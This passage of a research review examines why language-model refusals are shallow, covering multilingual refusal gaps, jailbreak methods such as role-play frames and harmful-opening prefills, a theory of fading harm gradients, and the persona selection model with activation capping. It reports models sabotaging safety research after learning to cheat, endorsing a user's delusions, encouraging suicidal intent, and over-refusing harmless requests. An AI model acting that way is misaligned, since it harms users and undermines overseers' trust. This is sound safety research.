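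The weakening comes partly from the algorithm, which samples several replies to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. If every reply is a refusal with full marks, or every reply fails equally, none scores above the average and the model gets no training signal from the reward. A framed request that always gets a harmful answer can therefore be in the training set without the reward correcting the model's behavior.

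After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model blocked 99.9% of harmful requests but refused 74.3% of harmless ones that look risky, up from 1.7%. Without the chat template, the share of harmful requests it blocked fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points. This drop is weaker evidence than the increase in refusals of harmless requests, because another model, Qwen3-4B, lost 13.8 points without the template even before the extra safety training.

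Liu and colleagues then added harmless requests containing the sensitive words, and trained the model to give the same answer whether or not the template was visible. Over-refusal fell to 31.0%, while the model still blocked 97.1% of harmful requests. However, a version trained only on supervised examples blocked fewer of the disguised requests from WildJailbreak, 76.0% compared with 84.8% before. It had probably blocked some of the earlier ones by reacting to keywords.

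The form of the refusal may play a part. *Refuse without Refusal* compared training on examples that all contain the same refusal statement with training on examples that use 15 different ones. The model trained on varied statements answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful, but still fewer than a model trained on explanations with no refusal statement. Repeating a stock phrase is therefore only part of the problem.

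### Refusals that carry over

Models don't fail on almost every new phrasing of a harmful request, as they would if they had learned only the wording of their safety data. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-27B trained to refuse in five areas of risk. This version complied with almost none of the requests on a standard safety test, even after 19 kinds of linguistic change, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the original model. But it was much less safe than the original on adversarial prompts outside the five areas.

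Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 1.9% of them in English and under 4% in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Russian. The rate rose to 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B's rate was below 8% in every language except Yoruba, where it was 56.6%.

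In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added three languages and tested Qwen2.5-14B. The resource class in the table rates how much data and technology exist for each language, on a scale from 0 to 5. Separation measures how distinctly harmful and harmless prompts cluster in the model's activations, with a maximum of 1.

| Language | Resource class | Harmful prompts not refused | Separation |
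|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |

These percentages include confused answers as well as useful ones, but they still suggest that refusal carries over fairly well to Belarusian, which is close to Russian, a language with far more training data. When Ivanova added the English refusal direction to the model's activations, the share of prompts it didn't refuse fell to 43% in Tajik and 41% in Bashkir. The model can therefore refuse in these languages, but the harmful requests don't trigger refusal strongly enough.

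Training matters as well as the language. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after safety training only in high-resource languages, attacks on a multilingual version of AdvBench succeeded 1.2% of the time against Gemma-2-9B and 5.9% against Qwen3-8B. On another multilingual test, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 23.4%.

The coverage theory is useful only if it can predict such gaps. Otherwise, "not covered by training" means only that the model complied. For languages, the theory could reasonably predict that refusal carries over to those in which the model represents harmful requests much as it does in the languages of its safety training. Ranking the five languages by separation gives almost the right order.

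This doesn't explain compliance in role-play, where the model's activations over the request still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Explaining that requires a further claim about what training tied refusal to. Training may have tied it to requests made of the Assistant, as suggested earlier, or to situations where the expected reply is advice rather than a scene or a report. Researchers can test either claim by varying only the relevant feature and checking whether refusal changes.

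### Whether scale closes the gap

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not solve either problem. A larger model trained on the same objectives still has the same conflicts between them, and each new ability lets it process another kind of input that safety training may not cover. Their main example is GPT-4's ability to read encoded requests. In their tests, however, the most effective role-play prompt worked less often on GPT-4 (75% of requests) than on GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%). The two models also differed in their safety training, so neither the encoding result nor the role-play result isolates the effect of size.

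Later comparisons mostly find a weak relationship between size and robustness. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that larger models tended to resist attacks better, but it tested only seven, so the trend could be chance. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was about twice as vulnerable as a Llama model less than half its size. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found almost no overall correlation between size and robustness among small models. As mismatched generalization predicts, larger models were more vulnerable to two attacks written in readable language, perhaps because they understood the prompts better.

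*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family, up to 7 billion parameters, took up to 20 times as much computation to jailbreak as smaller ones, but attacks eventually succeeded about as often. Running a larger model also takes more computation, so some of the increase may not reflect extra attempts.

Frontier systems show a similar pattern. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared scores on a difficult science test with resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. These results support the claim that scale alone isn't enough, but they don't show that scale widens the gap.

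The most informative experiment varied size and safety training separately. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) mainly tested classifiers, models that sort text into categories, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Without safety training, larger models were sometimes much more robust to attack and sometimes no more robust. In spam detection, a model over 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. When the researchers trained the models on attacked examples, the larger ones needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness.

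Howe and colleagues also tested whether this training protected models against different attacks. The training attacks added a machine-optimized string at the end of the text. When the string appeared slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When it appeared at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably, whatever its size. Larger models can therefore get more protection from each safety example, but in this experiment they still needed examples closer to the new attack. To run a similar test for role-play, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same refusals of harmful role-play requests, then measure harmful compliance and over-refusal in unfamiliar frames.

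## The proof that the training signal fades after the opening tokens

The coverage argument concerns which requests the training signal reaches, while another line of theory concerns which tokens of a reply it reaches. Qi and colleagues argued informally, as described earlier, that harmful openings rarely occur during reinforcement learning and so are rarely penalized. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) tries to prove the stronger claim that the standard objective produces shallow models however well developers optimize it. The earlier *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a reply as a series of moves between states and refusal as a state that a safe model never leaves. Young objects that this describes shallowness without explaining why training causes it.

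### Expected harm, token by token

Young fixes a single prompt and assumes a function that gives every complete reply $y$ a harm score between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}).$$

This is the RLHF objective given earlier, with harm as a negative reward and the base model as the reference. The weight $\lambda$ corresponds to $1/\beta$, so a larger $\lambda$ means stronger pressure to avoid harm.

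Only a finished reply has a harm score, so let $h_t$ be the average score over all the ways the current model might complete the reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Then $h_0$ is the model's average harm on this prompt, and $h_T$ is the score of the reply it wrote. Each new token can move $h_t$ up or down, but the average change is zero because $h_{t-1}$ already averages over every possible next token.

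Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the average squared size of that move:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big].$$

Added up over the whole reply, the $I_t$ equal the variance of the harm score.

A toy model with two tokens shows how this works. The first token refuses with probability 0.9, which leads to a harm of 0, or complies with probability 0.1, which leads to a harm of 1. The second token changes only the wording. Expected harm starts at 0.1, so a refusal lowers it by 0.1 and compliance raises it by 0.9:

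$$I_1 = 0.9\,(0.1)^2 + 0.1\,(0.9)^2 = 0.09, \qquad I_2 = 0.$$

### From harm information to the gradient

Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ along a gradient, the direction in which a small change has the most effect. Young's central theorem splits the gradient of expected harm into one term for each position:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

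The second quantity in the covariance, the score function, is the change in parameters that would make token $y_t$ more likely. The covariance is large when a parameter change favours the same tokens that raise expected harm. If no possible next token changes expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position adds nothing to the training signal.

The proof begins with a standard identity, that the gradient is the average of the product of the harm score and the sum of the score functions at all positions. Young writes the harm score as $h_0$ plus all the moves in $h_t$, and multiplies out. When a move comes before a token, it is already known when the model picks the token, so its product with that token's score function averages to zero because the score function does. When a move comes after a token, the product averages to zero because the move does, given everything before it. Only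 the products of a move and a score function at the same position remain.

In the toy model, let $z$ be the log-odds that the first token complies. The score function for $z$ is 0.9 when the model complies and −0.1 when it refuses, and its covariance with $h_1$ is $0.1 \times 1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Raising $z$ by a small amount therefore raises expected harm by 0.09 times that amount. For the second token, $h_2$ doesn't depend on which token the model chooses, so the covariance is zero.

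Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which harm can no longer change. Beyond it, the gradient of expected harm is exactly zero. Real models don't reach the horizon after a few tokens, because they always give some probability to an apology followed by the burglary guide. For these models, a second result shows that the gradient from position $t$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, where $I_t$ is the harm information at that position, so positions with little harm information get only a weak signal.

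### How far training moves the model

Young also derives an upper limit on how far the trained model ends up from the base model. When the pressure $\lambda$ is small, the KL divergence at position $t$ is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$, so a position with a lot of harm information may still change little. In the toy model, the divergence is about $0.045\lambda^2$ at the first token and zero at the second.

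The approximation fails when $\lambda$ is large. At $\lambda = 10$, it gives a divergence of 4.5 for the first token, but the true figure is about 0.1, because the toy model already refuses 90% of the time and its refusal rate cannot exceed 100%. Real safety training is closer to this case, since it can change a model from giving mostly harmful replies to giving almost none.

The conclusion about later tokens still holds, however. As in the earlier discussion of competing objectives, a fully optimized model gives each reply $y$ a probability proportional to $P_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}$. If harm depends only on the first $k$ tokens, the exponential factor is the same for every continuation of those tokens and cancels. The base model's probabilities are then optimal for the rest of the reply, for any $\lambda$.

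Transformers use the same parameters at every position, so a change that makes the first token safer will also disturb later ones. Young shows that the resulting divergence at later tokens is uncorrelated with harm, and predicts that a chat model far into a harmful answer may differ from its base model but should be no more likely to switch to a refusal. Testing this requires measuring how often both models recover in this way, as well as their KL divergence.

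### Does the opening settle the harm?

The theorem's explanation of why training mostly changes the first few tokens holds only if those tokens largely determine whether the answer is harmful. An opening refusal nearly does, since even a base model rarely gives harmful help after a full apology. A harmful opening has much less effect on the outcome, because Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully less than half the time after five tokens of a harmful answer, so a good deal must still have depended on the later tokens.

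Suppose that after a compliant first token, the toy model's second token makes the reply harmless half the time. Then $I_1$ is 0.0225 and $I_2$ is 0.025, so the second token matters slightly more than the first. If training then cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 10% to 0.1%, both values fall to about 0.00025. The second token still affects the outcome as much as before when the first is compliant, but compliant openings are now so rare that training hardly ever has a chance to correct what follows them.

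This is the informal reason that Qi and colleagues gave, restated in Young's terms. A shallow model is optimal if the opening determines the harm, but a deep one is optimal if harmful openings are just rare. With $\lambda = 10$, the optimal version of the modified toy model turns back more than 99.99% of the time after a compliant opening. Ordinary training may never reach this optimum, because the signal becomes too weak first. Young's claim that shallow alignment is optimal therefore seems too strong for harmful openings, where the measurements suggest that rarity is a large part of the explanation.

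The reward may also depend on more than a few tokens. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that measured safety training, shortened the replies in preference datasets and trained reward models on what was left. On one dataset, a reward model trained on full replies scored 75.9% on a standard test, compared with 76.4% for one trained on the first 40% of each reply and 69.9% for one trained on the first quarter. On another dataset, the model trained on full replies scored 66.0%, compared with 72.2% for the first half and 62.4% for the first third.

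These reward models therefore gained little from the second half of a reply, but their accuracy fell when they had less than about a third of it, which suggests that the signal extends well past the opening words. Both datasets cover preferences in general, however, and a reward model could need less text to tell a refusal from a burglary guide than to tell a good essay from a mediocre one.

### A penalty for failing to recover

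Young proposes adding a third term to the training objective, computed on partial replies from a chosen collection of harmful openings. At each position $t$, the term penalizes the model according to the probability that the next token is not a recovery token, which signals a turn towards refusal. The penalty has weight $b = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$, where $\mu$ sets its overall strength and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes it weaker deeper into the reply.

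Beyond the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty has an exact form. If the base model would produce a recovery token with probability $p_0$, the trained model should do so with probability

$$p = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(p_0) + b\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p_0) = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

The penalty adds $b$ to the log-odds of recovering, which multiplies the odds by $e^b$. With $b = 5$, the odds rise about 148-fold:

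| Base model's chance of recovering | Trained model's chance, $b = 5$ |
|---|---|
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% |

If the base model's chance were one in a million, reaching 50% would require $b$ to be about 13.8. The discount also shrinks $b$ at later tokens. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $b$ starts at 5, then $b$ is only about 1.8 by the 101st token, and a base chance of 1% becomes about 6%.

The penalty is therefore least effective where it is most needed, far into a fluent harmful answer that the base model would almost never abandon. A stronger penalty moves the model further from the base model, which Young expects to reduce its general ability. Refusing halfway through can also be worse than finishing the reply with some context.

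These figures assume that the penalty and the KL term weight each opening equally. In Young's objective they do not, because the penalty samples from the chosen harmful openings and the KL term samples from the model's own replies. Young notes that this multiplies $b$ by the ratio of the two frequencies, which is very large for an opening that the model avoids, so the real effect on such openings could be much greater than in the table. The guarantee still covers only the kinds of opening in the collection.

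Young reports no experiments, but the recovery training described earlier rests on the same idea and worked well. That training kept the ordinary supervised objective and added examples that start from a harmful opening, which seems to conflict with Young's view that deeper safety training needs a different objective rather than more data. Such examples evidently help, though more of the usual kind may not.

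Recovery tokens are also a crude measure. Young's examples include "I", which begins many refusals but could also begin a burglar's line in a story.

### Explanations that don't depend on harm

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* explains the same concentration by how predictable the tokens are. The paper calls a model's tendency to continue as it began "autoregressive consistency". Because of this tendency, the base model can already predict much of a refusal after the opening, and it learns little from tokens it can already predict. In supervised fine-tuning, if the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the training pushes up that token's raw score with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.95 for a token the model gave a 5% chance and 0.01 for one it gave 99%. The surprising tokens in a refusal come mostly at the start, so most of the learning happens there. The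 paper proves versions of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The proofs assume that the base model becomes almost certain of each next token after some point. The researchers tested this on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5. The researchers reasonably say that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible. But at 0.5 the training signal is still half its maximum, and the paper's bound on late gradients no longer rules anything out. The main theorem also limits how far the parameters can move over all of training, which by itself limits how much late tokens can change. The measurements support the claim that the signal is weaker at later positions, but not that it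 is close to zero.

The same paper reports that inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal led Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B to continue with harmful text more than 75% of the time. A refusal opening therefore prevents a harmful reply only as long as the model writes the rest of the reply itself.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), attribute the pattern to token position. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the divergence between the chat and base models on harmful requests fell from about 1.8 to 0.5 over the first 20 tokens. They define a measure of gradient size at each position, but their evidence is about the probabilities that training produced, which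 the other two accounts also explain. Position alone is unlikely to be the cause, because pretraining also goes through text in order and still teaches models to predict late tokens well.

Bach and colleagues' intervention is more informative. As the chat model wrote, they reduced the probability of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did. When Llama-3.1-8B was given a harmful opening to continue, this cut the rate of harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. This is good evidence that the chat model fails to recover from a harmful opening partly because it stays close to the base model late in a reply. But the tokens were mostly punctuation and formatting, so the intervention may have strengthened all the effects of chat training, including those unrelated to safety.

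Bach and colleagues then trained models to make such tokens less likely without the edit. With longer harmful openings, the rate of harmful replies fell from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. They did not report over-refusal.

All three accounts predict that ordinary safety training changes the opening most, and imply that later tokens need a separate training signal. Young's account and the one based on predictability also overlap mathematically. If the model is nearly certain of its next token, expected harm can hardly change, so predictable tokens carry little harm information. But unpredictable tokens can also carry little harm information. After "I cannot help with that", for example, a model could explain itself in many ways, all of them harmless. Supervised fine-tuning can still teach it which explanation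 to give, but the choice doesn't affect Young's objective.

*ShallowDefend* helps to separate these accounts because its models state a decision before they reply. If position alone mattered, training would have changed the first token most, but the change peaked near the decision. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe in every case, even before training. The decision therefore came close to determining whether the reply was harmful, as Young's theory requires. Predictability could also explain the peak near the decision, since a fixed format leaves the model little choice until it has to decide.

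### What a theory of one prompt can say about role-play

Young's theorems apply to one prompt at a time. Each prompt has its own distribution of harm information, and Young offers no way to combine these distributions. Young acknowledges that a model could learn to recover at any depth on its training prompts and still be shallow on new ones. As in the coverage argument, a framed request that never appears in training contributes no gradient at any position. The model's response to it then depends on how the changes made for other prompts carry over, which the theorems don't address.

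The theory also covers only the reply, starting from its first token. In the models that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests had mostly faded before that point. Young's results can help explain why a model that has started to answer in character doesn't stop, but not why the story led it to start that way.

Even when developers include role-play in training, the theory assumes a known harm function, whereas in practice the score has to come from a reward model. If the reward model scores a burglary guide in a character's voice as harmless fiction, equal to a refusal, the score doesn't vary between those replies. No token then receives a signal to avoid the guide, although it would work just as well outside the story. A reward model whose score depends mainly on the opening would create its own harm horizon, regardless of where the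 real harm lies.

If the reward is accurate, the theory predicts that training on role-play requests should have its largest effect near the point where the scene turns into instructions. A story can spend a paragraph on the street and the weather before it reaches the lock, so whether the reply is harmful may stay undecided long after the opening. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction. Researchers could measure the divergence between the model before and after training along in-character replies, and check whether it is largest at that point or still at the first few tokens.

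## The theory that the assistant is one character among many

A theory about characters could explain why a story leads a model to answer in character, which Young's theorems do not explain. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that pretraining teaches a language model to write in the voices of many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They do not claim that the idea is new. Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators of agents in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues proposed role-play as a way to understand chatbots in 2023.

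### A cast of characters

To predict the next line of a novel, a political speech or an argument on a web forum, a model needs some picture of who is speaking and what that person wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to imitate many different speakers. A base model will work as a crude assistant if the prompt looks like a transcript in which an "Assistant" answers questions, because it continues with whatever such a character would plausibly write.

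On this theory, training after pretraining is evidence about who the Assistant is. Each rewarded reply makes the characters who would have written it more probable and the others less so. Training still leaves a range of possible characters, and the text of a conversation can shift their probabilities again. Marks and colleagues explain one kind of jailbreak this way. If a prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, those examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

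They do not spell out what the theory implies for role-play. The natural inference is that refusal is partly a trait of the Assistant, so a frame that calls up somebody else can leave it behind. With $c$ for the context and $p$ for a character, the probability of a refusal would be

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid c) = \sum_p P(p \mid c)\,P(\text{refuse} \mid p, c).$$

In an invented example, a model has a 99% chance of writing as the Assistant, who refuses the burglary request 99% of the time. Otherwise it writes as another character, who refuses 5% of the time, so overall it refuses 98% of the time. Now suppose the request is put in a frame that is 1,000 times as likely to appear in text where the other character is speaking as in text where the Assistant is. The chance that the model writes as the Assistant falls to about 9%, and the overall refusal rate falls to 13%, even though the Assistant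 still refuses 99% of the time.

The theory suggests why refusal would not always extend to the other characters a model can play. Nearly all training after pretraining consists of conversations between a user and the Assistant, so the model would mostly learn how that one character behaves.

### Evidence that training shapes a character

The best evidence for the theory comes from training that generalizes in unexpected ways. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to insert security flaws into code, and the models began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues reason that someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, so the training made a malicious Assistant more probable. The same code doesn't have this effect when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for it to be insecure, presumably because the examples then show only obedience. A shorter account,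 Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, describes a similar case in which Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sabotaged safety research. Asking for the cheating during training prevented the sabotage.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment closer to role-play. The researchers fine-tuned the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people helping each other, half with a polite helper and half with a dismissive one. In half of the stories of each kind, someone tells the helper not to do something. A polite helper then starts talking about bees, and a dismissive one about crows. In ordinary chats after training, the Assistant showed the polite character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%, averaged over this version and one with the animals swapped. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive character's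 habit became the more common one.

So the model had learned both habits, and the character it was playing determined which one it showed. If refusal also depends on the character, role-play could remove it. But safety training is much longer and more varied than one pass over 8,000 stories, so refusal may depend less on any one character.

The paper also says its results may conflict with the persona selection model, because the stories contain no AIs. On a strict reading of the theory, writing a story about a saboteur is evidence about an author, not about the Assistant. Yet in another experiment, 100 sabotage stories among 6,000 were enough to make GPT-4.1 give harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, though it gave none when the user stayed polite.

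### Measuring distance from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for different characters inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They compiled 275 roles, including consultant, reviewer, ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another model. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, so each model gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model marked whether each reply was in character.

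For every role that a model played convincingly, the researchers averaged its activations over all the tokens of its replies. They did the same for the default Assistant, using either no system prompt or one that told the model to answer as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference

$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar h_i,$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the average for role $i$ and $N$ is the number of roles the model fully played. The further a reply's activations lie along $v$, the more the model resembles its default self.

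The same subtraction would produce an axis for any role, including a pirate, so the existence of the Assistant Axis means little. The more interesting result comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the roles differ most without using the default Assistant. In all three models, that direction ran from fantastical characters to sober professionals such as evaluators and reviewers. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end, but somewhere in the middle on the next nine components. The direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer of each model. A list with fewer fantastical roles, such as ghosts and bards, might have had a different main direction.

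The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. When the researchers ran the chat model's replies through the base version of Gemma, they found nearly the same main directions. They also took the axis from two chat models and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences about their job or personality. Steering towards the Assistant end led to completions that described more therapists and consultants, and fewer speakers with a religious purpose.

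Even if the assistant is a kind of character that the model learned in pretraining, refusal may be a partly new behaviour that later training added. The base version of Llama-2 gave harmful replies to most harmful instructions. Marks and colleagues report that a small share of a chat model's internal features, under 1% in one study, first appear after pretraining, and that these often concern refusal.

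### Distance and harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether personas affect safety by giving three models 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question, sampled from an existing collection. The models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the combinations. Without the persona, they gave harmful replies to the same kind of question 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

However, the collection pairs each question with a persona likely to want to answer it, such as an eco-extremist asked how to disrupt businesses. In the eight-way experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, a role on its own raised harmful compliance only slightly. The much larger gap here is probably due more to the choice of villains than to role-play in general.

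Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful replies considerably but raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended boycotts instead of vandalism. Counting only refusals would have missed most of this improvement.

Steering away from the Assistant increased harm only a little before the text started to become incoherent. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found the same asymmetry across nine languages. Steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of clear, useful help with harmful requests from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away raised it only to 57.7%. The comparison is uneven because the steering away was weaker and the starting rate was already high. Still, the evidence that steering towards the Assistant prevents harm is stronger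 than the evidence that steering away causes it.

Lu and colleagues tested distance more directly in another experiment. The model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten unrelated questions, then received one of 440 harmful questions in the next turn. The further its first reply was from the Assistant, the more often its second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Replies at the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones.

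Much of the rest depends on who the character is. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful replies. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a separate axis that divides harmful personas from harmless ones, with the default assistant near the harmless group. An angel could be far from the Assistant on the first axis and close to it on the second. Lu and colleagues conclude only that leaving the Assistant makes harmful traits possible, not that it causes them. So characters other than the Assistant can refuse too, as Hu and colleagues' experiments with a "safety monitor" persona had suggested.

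### Drifting away without a jailbreak

Models can also leave the Assistant's usual range when nobody assigns them a role. Lu and colleagues had three leading models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant in the conversations about coding and writing but drifted well away from it in those about emotional problems and the nature of AI.

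The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away.

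The results could be serious. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced they had discovered a new kind of AI mind and mentioned that their relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, the simulated user showed signs of suicidal intent, and Llama encouraged their wish to leave the world behind. Individual conversations with simulated users don't show how common such failures are.

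A model can also drift back toward the Assistant. After a prompt had made Qwen play a dealer in inside information, questions about the dealer's past moved it further from the Assistant, and requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. It had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but once it returned to the usual range, it refused a question about obtaining a fake passport in half of the attempts. In long conversations studied by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, characters likewise faded faster when the user asked about recipes and travel.

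### Keeping the model near the Assistant

If distance from the Assistant contributes to harm, limiting the distance should reduce it. For this, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which changes the state $h$ only when the model has moved too far:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. With $\tau = 5$, a state at position 3 moves up to 5, and a state at position 7 stays there. Ordinary steering would move both. The researchers set $\tau$ near the average position of the default Assistant and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

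Capping cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no measured loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with the cap on, the models suggested that the user seek contact with other people and no longer endorsed the user's delusions.

Even with this reduction, more than a quarter of the persona prompts produced harmful replies. The researchers also appear to have chosen the layers and the threshold using the same tests they report, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. None of the four ability tests measured over-refusal or the quality of fiction, although a method that keeps a model close to a consultant character seems most likely to do damage in fiction.

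Some changes that accompany movement along the axis do not depend on it. In *Social Priors* (2026), models fine-tuned on descriptions of AI users acquired beliefs and also shifted away from the Assistant, but capping the shift did not change those beliefs.

### Leaving the Assistant or persuading it

The formula for refusal given earlier has two factors, and a frame could lower either. It could make another character more probable, so that the model stops playing the Assistant. Or the model could go on playing the Assistant, who now accepts that the request is legitimate, as a librarian might fetch a book on poisons for a crime novelist. Both produce the same harmful reply, but they make different predictions:

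| Test | If the model leaves the Assistant | If the Assistant is persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Position on the Assistant Axis | Moves away before the reply | Stays near the Assistant |
| Capping | Restores safe replies | Has little effect |
| Removing the stated purpose but keeping the character | Has little effect | Restores refusal |
| Asking the Assistant afterwards about the same request | It objects | It defends the answer |

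No study appears to have run all of these tests on the same framed requests. The last test is the weakest, because a model's later explanation may not reflect what produced its reply.

Some evidence counts against the idea that role-play works by persuading the model. Role-play left the contrast between harmful and harmless requests mostly intact when measured over the words of the request. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite work by Qin and colleagues in which role-playing models gave harmful help even though their written reasoning acknowledged the safety risks. But a model could recognize that a request is dangerous and still accept a reason to help. A better measurement would track whether the model represents the user's purpose as legitimate, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to do with inferred motives.

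Other evidence suggests that at least some frames don't move the model completely away from the Assistant. Chowdhury and colleagues' most effective frame was academic threat analysis, and analysts, researchers and reviewers are among the characters closest to the Assistant on Lu and colleagues' axis. Nobody seems to have measured where the threat-analysis frame puts a model on that axis, but it is probably not far from the Assistant. A professional frame may work by giving a character much like the Assistant a reason to help, or by weakening refusal in some way that has little to do with character.

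A model may also keep much of the Assistant character while it plays a role. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-3-4B responding as its default self, playing one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story. The study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Features that produce the Assistant's typical behaviour, such as offering help or reassurance, were active on average in 82% of default samples and 57% of role-play samples, but were almost absent in stories.

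Role-play also activated what Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. One of its features was active in over 90% of role-play samples for each persona but under 8% of default samples. Suppressing such features often made the model sound like an assistant trying to play a character. A related feature was sometimes active without role-play, including in 23% of samples where the user expressed stress. This resembles the emotional drift in Lu and colleagues' larger models.

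In this model, a persona seems to be added on top of the Assistant rather than to replace it. But the researchers tested only harmless personas and no harmful requests. If jailbreak personas have the same structure, a model could lose its refusals while keeping most of the Assistant's other habits, and "leaving the Assistant" would be a much narrower change than the phrase suggests.

A change of character explains the malicious personas fairly well, because the choice of character makes such a difference and capping prevents over half of the harm. Zhong and Li's persona steering also supports this explanation, though it used no role-play prompts. For professional frames, persuasion is at least as plausible an explanation.

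### Where the theory is incomplete

If only the Assistant character refused requests, a chat model should stop refusing when it writes something other than the Assistant's side of a conversation. Such text usually looks like a base model's. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as if it were part of a computer file when the usual chat markers were missing. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time Marks and colleagues gave it the opening of a document with instructions for making a biological weapon.

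Another of their experiments had the model continue the user's message. The user promises to flip a coin to decide between a task Claude likes and a harmful one it dislikes, and the text stops just before the result. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned a probability of 88% to the outcome leading to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. The Assistant's preferences had apparently influenced text that was supposed to come from the user.

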